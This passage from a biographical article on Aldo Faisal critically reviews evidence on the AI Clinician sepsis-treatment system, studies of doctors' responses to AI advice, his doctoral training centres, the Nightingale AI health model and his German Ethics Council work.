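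Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method scores a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply shows that the system had not merely learnt to withhold treatment. But it also confirms that the method can favour a policy by scoring it on healthier patients, and recommending more of one drug does not rule out that this raised the AI Clinician's score. The team acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem".

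Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure could collapse, respond to the drug and return to normal within one step. The model might then learn to give vasopressors to people with normal pressure. The reply conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data.

The critics wanted the system to be rewarded for restoring blood pressure as well as for survival. The team answered this point better, noting that previous trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments improving short-term measurements had sometimes reduced long-term survival.

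Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour steps. They presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their model recommended no treatment. The AI Clinician's team rightly answered that one example proves little, and that a different model trained on different patients could not show how the AI Clinician would behave.

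The critics had also asked for evidence that the table of transitions fitted the data. The team simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the records. The model therefore reproduces average mortality under the care patients received, but this simulation cannot establish whether it can predict the results of different care.

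Jeter and colleagues used the published patient numbers to calculate a sepsis rate of 83.5 per cent in the Philips data, which they themselves called absurd. In its reply, the AI Clinician team added 901,383 patients whom the calculation had left out and got a rate of about 10.4 per cent. The team defended excluding many hospitals, saying their records were too incomplete to use. It also agreed that its analysis of which variables mattered most could not explain an individual recommendation, and stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

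### Testing for dangerous recommendations

The Imperial group later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to look for dangerous doses among the AI Clinician's recommendations. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research, then compared the system's choices with the doctors' in MIMIC-III.

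| Hazard | How often doctors did this in the situation described | AI Clinician compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 53.7% | Less often |
| Highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% | No significant difference |
| Highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% | Less often |

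Over the whole dataset, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079, about 7 per cent fewer. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The new version made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

Some of the doctors' choices may have been reasonable. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less ill, and some untreated patients were probably near the end of life. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. The system broke a set of sensible rules less often than doctors did, but the study did not test whether patients would do better. Festor and colleagues said this was because off-policy evaluation is difficult.

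Their estimates illustrate that difficulty. The original AI policy scored 99.5, the safer one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, these scores would mean that almost every patient survived under the original policy and that half of the doctors' patients died. Actual 90-day mortality in the original MIMIC-III sample was 18.9 per cent.

### How doctors respond to the advice

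The system's effect on patients would also depend on whether doctors followed its advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to each prescribe both treatments for 16 patient cases on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

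AI advice shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, or 85 when it came with an explanation. With or without an explanation, it shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice, so asking doctors whether an explanation helps may be a poor way to test it. The experiment measured only how the advice influenced doses, since nobody knew the best dose for each patient.

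In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, an independent group led from Carnegie Mellon University, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from the same Boston hospital. They watched 24 intensive care doctors and other senior clinical staff reason aloud about four cases, chosen because the system's advice differed from what doctors had usually done. Participants matched the system's choice about 42 per cent of the time when they saw its advice and 33 per cent when they did not. Explanations made the advice seem more useful but did not increase agreement, much as in the Imperial experiment.

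Half of the participants followed only part of the advice. For example, they might take the vasopressor recommendation but change the fluid dose or wait to see how the patient responded. Seven ignored the system throughout, three followed it fully in some cases and dismissed it in others, and two always accepted at least part of it.

Several found its doses odd. One compared 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eleven wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs. The system has no access to these tests, an example of the missing information behind the 2018 paper's main weakness.

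The Imperial group next used a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors six cases each. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it dangerous in two of the cases. Doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the dangerous recommendations, or 92 per cent including those they would refer to a senior colleague. They would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones. The dangerous doses were extreme, so doctors might miss subtler errors.

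The Carnegie Mellon researchers and colleagues later studied a different model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The model's estimated value was higher than the doctors' overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians and had a panel of five experts rate the possible treatments. Physicians chose a best-rated treatment in 47.1 per cent of cases without advice and in 56.3 per cent with a single recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have led to a best-rated treatment in 31.8 per cent of cases. Physicians often improved poor advice by choosing a slightly different dose, so a model's score on old records may be a poor guide to its effect on care.

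### How far hospital testing has gone

Imperial planned to begin in shadow mode, running the system on real patient data without showing its advice to the treating doctors. The first study, XP1, was to include 15 patients in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, far too few to measure an effect on survival. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary on the Health Research Authority's website, gives a planned duration of 19 months. Off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed batches of patient data with names removed. The work allowed the team to connect its software to hospital records and check the advice on current British patients, whereas the original model had been trained on data from Americans treated between 2001 and 2012.

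The second study, described in Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system in real time at the bedside in three intensive care units at Imperial's NHS trust and one at University College London Hospitals, with 64 participants, counting both patients and doctors. Imperial planned to record technical failures, how often staff used the system, whether doctors agreed with its doses and whether they would change their prescriptions. Survival was not among the outcomes. The aim was to prepare for a large randomised trial.

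A February 2026 copy of the registry entry still listed this study as not yet enrolling. A June 2026 copy of the entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as unknown. It shows that the team last updated the entry on 28 February 2023, the planned start date, and expected to finish the study that June. The study may have run, stalled or never begun, and none of these registry copies contains results. The XP1 entry lists that study as enrolling, although the XP2 entry describes XP1's testing in the past tense.

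University statements suggest more progress. When Faisal took up his Bayreuth chair in 2022, the University of Bayreuth said that London hospitals were installing the system, and in 2024 Imperial said it was on trial there. Nagendran and colleagues also referred to an "ongoing prospective evaluation" in 2023. All three descriptions would fit a system running in shadow mode, so they do not establish that doctors used its advice to treat patients, let alone that patients benefited.

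Faisal said in 2018 that the team was "seeking to commercialise" the system, because it could help patients only as a product that hospitals could prescribe. The team has since been forming a company and extending the work to children. Each new setting needs its own testing. The 2025 review *Beyond Prediction* describes an attempt to assess whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49 per cent had received no treatment.

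## Training centres, the Bayreuth chair, public roles and honours

In 2019, the year after the AI Clinician paper appeared, Faisal became founding director of the UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Healthcare at Imperial. UKRI is the public body that funds much British research, and its Centres for Doctoral Training each train groups of PhD students in one field. Faisal now directs two of them. Both are called AI4Health, according to Imperial College London's *AI Minister visits Imperial to see pioneering AI research to improve healthcare*.

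### The doctoral training centres

The AI for Healthcare centre offers a four-year PhD to clinicians and to students of computer science, mathematics and engineering. Experts in both AI and healthcare supervise them. Brogan wrote in *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding* that the research would aim to make nurses more productive, detect disease earlier and monitor health more precisely.

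Graduates also have to understand regulation, because it limits how hospitals can use medical software. FindAPhD's *PhD opportunities at the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Digital Healthcare* advertises the newer centre as preparing them for a "highly regulated healthcare technology market". The centres work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, and with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments. Whittall writes in *Leading Professor to advise German government on AI and healthcare* that the purpose is to make new AI fit the rules from the outset, but does not describe what either body contributes.

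At the centres' industry day in September 2025, Alex Zaretsky of the British Standards Institute discussed certifying AI as a medical device. Paul Comerford of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke about using no more personal data than necessary.

UKRI contributed £7.1 million to the AI for Healthcare centre, and funding from industry partners and Imperial brought the total to £20 million. The centre aimed to train 100 PhD and clinical PhD fellows. In November 2023, the NHS R&D Forum's *New £28m Centre to forge the next generation of AI digital healthcare* announced the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Digital Healthcare, which would train over 120 researchers. At the 2025 industry day, Faisal gave a combined target of 233 PhD students by 2032, according to the blog that carries Imperial College London's *PhD Researchers Inspire at Public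 Engagement Showcase*.

The two budgets total £48 million, but a later biography, World Health Summit's *Aldo Faisal*, calls the centres the "£55m UKRI Centres in AI for Health". The £7 million difference is almost exactly what UKRI gave the older centre, so someone may have added that grant to a total that already included it. Later funding could also explain the gap. Schenker puts the centres at $60 million, or about £45 million at 2025 exchange rates, which is closer to the announced budgets.

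The centres' blog gives no figures for completed PhDs or graduates' careers, although the oldest group started in 2019 and should have begun finishing in 2023. In a presentation reported on the blog, students said that citations of the centres' research had risen by more than 80 per cent in two years. Citations usually rise as a young centre publishes more papers, so the increase is weak evidence of the quality of the training.

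In May 2025, more than 100 PhD researchers from five UKRI-funded centres met in York (Imperial College London, *AI4Health Centre showcases latest research at National UKRI Conference*, 2025). Simon Hanassab of Imperial was runner-up for a presentation prize with work on using AI to improve IVF treatment. Giulia Sanguedolce presented a model for recognising speech disorders across different diseases, and Simon Williamson presented a controlled trial of electrical brain stimulation for early Alzheimer's disease. A leading medical imaging conference accepted a paper by Connor Daly, another Imperial student, on tracking soft tissue in the spine during surgery without attaching markers to it.

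### A fellowship, a textbook and a new school

Faisal held a UKRI Turing AI Fellowship from 2021 to 2025, according to the German Ethics Council. Imperial College London puts its value at £2 million, including money from industry partners.

In 2020, Cambridge University Press published *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, a textbook Faisal wrote with Marc Deisenroth and Cheng Soon Ong. It teaches the linear algebra, calculus and probability that students need to follow machine learning methods. The World Health Summit biography describes it as an Amazon global top 10 title in computer science but gives no date. Amazon's rankings change constantly, so the ranking does not show how many copies the book has sold.

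Since 2024, Faisal has also co-directed Imperial's School of Convergence Science in Human and Artificial Intelligence. "Convergence science" is Imperial's term for bringing disciplines, industries and public bodies together to work on a shared problem. Schenker says the school has more than 250 research groups. Faisal had already been the first elected speaker of Imperial's cross-faculty AI network, representing over 200 academics.

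### The Bayreuth chair and the Live-in Lab

The Bayreuth chair covers digital health and data science in the life sciences. It is a W3 professorship, the highest grade in Germany, and belongs to a new faculty of food, nutrition and health in Kulmbach, near Bayreuth in northern Bavaria.

When Faisal took up the post, the University of Bayreuth listed four research areas. The first was AI for healthcare, including systems to support decisions in hospitals and help patients at home. The second was human augmentation, ranging from robots that restore the use of a hand or arm to devices that support memory and thinking. The third was how people and AI work together, especially how to make systems that people can understand and trust. The fourth was the foundations of AI, including reinforcement learning and causal inference, the study of how to separate cause from coincidence in data. The main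 weakness of the AI Clinician study was a problem of causal inference.

Faisal leads research at both Imperial and the University of Bayreuth's Kulmbach site, an arrangement Imperial calls a "borderless lab". In Bayreuth's *What does a professor of digital health actually do?*, he describes the Kulmbach group as one pillar of a laboratory that spans both universities. Kulmbach's plan for a flat fitted with sensors built on an existing "Living Lab" in London. Neither university explains how he divides his time between them.

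The Kulmbach version opened in December 2023 as the Live-in Lab. It occupies two flats where people cook, eat, clean, study and talk while sensors record them for hours or days. The equipment includes depth cameras, radar, air sensors and eye-tracking glasses. Participants can also wear sensors that measure their movement and the electrical activity of their muscles and brain. Faisal had earlier given the example of recording how often someone goes to the fridge, what they then eat and whether they consider their health.

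The lab extends his work with motion-capture suits beyond the hospital. According to the University of Bayreuth (2023), long recordings could help predict illness, improve rehabilitation and show how small changes in daily life affect health. The university also wants to recognise what a person intends to do and then help them do it.

The university describes the recording as "completely natural and non-invasive". It is non-invasive in that nothing enters the body, but people may not behave naturally in an unfamiliar flat full of cameras, particularly with electrodes on their heads. The claim that the lab is Europe's leading one of its kind also comes from the university, and the opening announcement reports no findings.

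### Nightingale AI

Faisal is currently working on Nightingale AI, an attempt to build a foundation model for health. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from a broad collection of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. He launched the project on 4 March 2025 at the Francis Crick Institute in London, alongside a new UKRI research hub for generative AI.

Faisal says in Raileanu's *Launching 'Nightingale AI'* that the model will learn only from healthcare data, unlike ChatGPT, which learnt from general text. The planned data include patient records, laboratory results, X-rays, genetic data and medical research papers. Marek Rei, a language model specialist at Imperial, co-leads the project.

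Accounts of how much data Nightingale has differ widely. Faisal told Schenker in 2025 that it involved "millions of anonymized healthcare records". An apparently later article, The Innovator's *How Nightingale AI Could Help Usher In Personalized Medicine*, says it was starting with 60,000 records already in the public domain. Both could be true if the team had access to millions of records and planned to use those 60,000 first, but neither article explains the difference.

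Before joining Nightingale, the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California worked with Imperial on a version of the AI Clinician for children. They combined 36,000 of the hospital's anonymised records with 20,000 from the NHS.

The long-term goal is to cover half a billion patients by 2030, which would include nearly everyone in the UK (about 65 million people) and the European Union (about 450 million). The goal depends on a European law due to take effect in March 2029, which leaves little time to negotiate access, prepare the records and train a model on them.

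The Nightingale team plans to use federated learning, which trains the software wherever records are stored, so the records never move. This reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it, because someone might be able to reconstruct personal details from what the software has learnt. A data protection officer therefore has to check the results by hand. The team is trying to automate the check, which would make training across many countries practical.

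The UK government awarded the project one million hours of graphics processing unit (GPU) time on Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol. GPUs are the chips used for most AI training. In *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data*, Silverman compares the award to the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Faisal mentioned "intense use of 5000 GPUs" to Schenker. Running that many GPUs at once would use up the million hours in just over eight days. The Innovator reports that the team expected more time.

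Faisal wants no company to own Nightingale. He compares it to Linux, the operating system that many companies use and help to develop but none controls. Companies can give money or other resources, but they cannot own or see the patient data. The health insurer Bupa is a sponsor, and public funding comes from UKRI and the European Union. Anyone can download and change Linux, but although Faisal has promised neutral ownership of Nightingale, he did not say in these interviews whether outsiders would be free to copy the finished model.

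Faisal told The Innovator that better understanding of disease could add two years to life expectancy, cut preventable deaths by 20 per cent and halve burnout among clinicians. The article gives no calculation behind these figures.

In their 2025 announcements, Silverman wrote that Faisal's team "will train" the model, and Sykes, in *The future of AI-powered healthcare showcased in San Francisco*, that it was "set to be trained". As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a finished model. Even a working model would not by itself mean better care. At the San Francisco event where Faisal presented Nightingale, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called the number of people who had received better care because of an AI tool "vanishingly small".

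### The case for Europe's health records

Nightingale is based on Faisal's view that Europe has an advantage over the United States in medical AI. American records are scattered among private insurers and hospitals. He gave Schenker the example of a cancer patient who becomes too ill to work, loses their employer's health insurance and disappears from the records. Nobody then knows whether the patient survived, so an AI model cannot learn whether the treatment worked. Public health systems can follow people from birth to death. The European Health Data Space, the law on which Nightingale's goal depends, should also help researchers reuse records across borders.

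The argument is strong on long-term outcomes, which many medical datasets lack, but weaker on how easily anyone can use the data today. At the 2025 industry day, Sinead O'Connor of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that even patients often struggle to get their own records under current rules.

Faisal's main example is a model trained and tested on millions of patients in Wales. It predicts who will go into hospital in the next three months, using six indicators that include age, gender, economic status and when people used health services. He told Schenker that it was about 80 per cent accurate, and that a mistaken warning would therefore annoy one patient in five.

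That conclusion does not follow, because most people will not go into hospital in any given three months. Suppose that 50 people in every 1,000 will, and that the model is right about 80 per cent of them and 80 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly warn 40 people and wrongly warn 190, so only about 17 per cent of the warnings would be right. The model could still help a family doctor decide whom to call first, as Faisal also suggested, but sending warnings straight to patients would needlessly alarm many of them.

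### The German Ethics Council

The German Ethics Council advises the Bundestag (the German parliament) and the Federal Government on ethical questions in science and medicine. It has 26 seats, and members serve four-year terms that can be renewed once. The Bundestag and the government each propose half of the members, and the President of the Bundestag formally appoints them.

Accounts of Faisal's appointment differ because of this two-step procedure. The University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Professor Nominated for the Ethics Council* (2024) says that the Federal Government appointed him, while the World Health Summit says that parliament did. The government nominated him, and Bärbel Bas, then President of the Bundestag, appointed him. The appointment took effect on 10 October 2024, according to the University of Bayreuth's *New Appointments to the German Ethics Council Announced* (2024). The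 German Ethics Council (2026) reported the same procedure in a later case, in which the government nominated the theologian Rana Alsoufi and Bas's successor appointed her.

Faisal describes himself as the first computer scientist and engineer on the Council. His main task there has been leading its working group on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the brain and nervous system. He moderated a public hearing on the technology in September 2025 and introduced another, on ethics and law, in March 2026.

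In his introduction, published in the German Ethics Council's *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026), Faisal argued that neurotechnology had already spread beyond the clinic and was entering work, education and leisure. Laura Bernáez Timón of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, gave the hearing some evidence for this. Her team had counted about 150 companies selling neurotechnology to consumers, up from about 40 a decade earlier. In a separate sample of 100 companies selling wellness devices, nearly 40 per cent offered no evidence for their claims.

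The group has not yet published its opinion. The German Ethics Council's July newsletter, *Infobrief* (2026), reported that work on it had advanced, and the Council's project page, *Neurotechnology*, lists it as in progress. The Council's first ad hoc opinion of the current term, published in June 2026, advised against a blanket ban on social media for children. Judith Simon led that work, and the newsletter mentions no particular contribution from Faisal.

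### Views on ethics and regulation

Faisal's stated goal on the Council is to bring ethics into technology while engineers are still designing it. He told Whittall that independent scientists have "a critical role in shaping ethical guidelines and regulations" for medical AI. The University of Bayreuth's *HealthTech Top Voice* (2025) summarises a May 2025 interview in which he also called for robust regulation to make medical AI safe.

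Faisal's laboratory builds neurotechnology, and his team has spun out companies from its research. Few people know the technology as well as he does, but rules on health data and brain devices could affect his own projects.

His most specific proposals concern brain devices. In a 2025 *Handelsblatt* interview, *Sollen Hirnsignale künftig mit dem Handy verschmelzen, Herr Faisal?*, he asked what happens if a person's brain adapts to a company's implant and the company then goes bankrupt. He wants devices to be secure against intruders but open enough for other companies to maintain and repair.

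He also worries about pressure to use such devices. If an implant let border guards see infrared light, a guard might need one to have a good career. Another of his concerns is dependence on foreign suppliers, since a government could threaten to switch off people's devices in a trade dispute. He wants Europe to build on its strength in devices that people can take off like glasses and that carry fewer physical risks.

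Faisal rejects the idea that innovation and human rights are naturally opposed. He argues that a device allowing a completely paralysed person to speak gives them back some control over their life.

### Honours and other appointments

The honours below come mainly from Imperial's staff page and the Ethics Council's profile.

| Kind | Honour | Awarding body | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | Support as an undergraduate and PhD student | German National Academic Foundation | Not given |
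| Competitive fellowship | PhD fellowship in basic biomedical research | Boehringer Ingelheim Foundation | Not given |
| Competitive fellowship | Junior research fellowship | Wolfson College, Cambridge | Not given |
| Competitive fellowship | Turing AI Fellowship | UKRI | 2021–2025 |
| Prize | Research Discovery Prize, $50,000 | Toyota Mobility Foundation | 2018 |
| Prize | Rosetrees Interdisciplinary Award, £300,000, shared with the AI Clinician team | Rosetrees Trust | 2022 |
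| Appointment | Associate investigator | MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences | 2013 |
| Appointment | Global Futures Council | World Economic Forum | 2016 |
| Appointment | Honorary senior research fellow | University of Oxford | 2016 |
| Appointment | German Ethics Council | President of the Bundestag, on the government's nomination | 2024 |

Faisal is also affiliated with the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. The Ethics Council dates this affiliation from 2010, while Imperial dates it from 2019. He is an associate editor of the journals *Scientific Data* and *PLOS Computational Biology*. According to Imperial, *Scientific American* voted his gaze-control research first among ten transformative ideas in 2016.

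The only source for some of his public roles is a biographical note that the University of Bayreuth published when he took up his chair. In it, the university describes him as a "Digital Healthcare Officer of the British Parliament" but doesn't explain what the post involved or when he held it. According to the note, during the Covid-19 pandemic he also sat on a national emergency committee for critical care and chaired Covid-ICU, a national evaluation of intensive care units.
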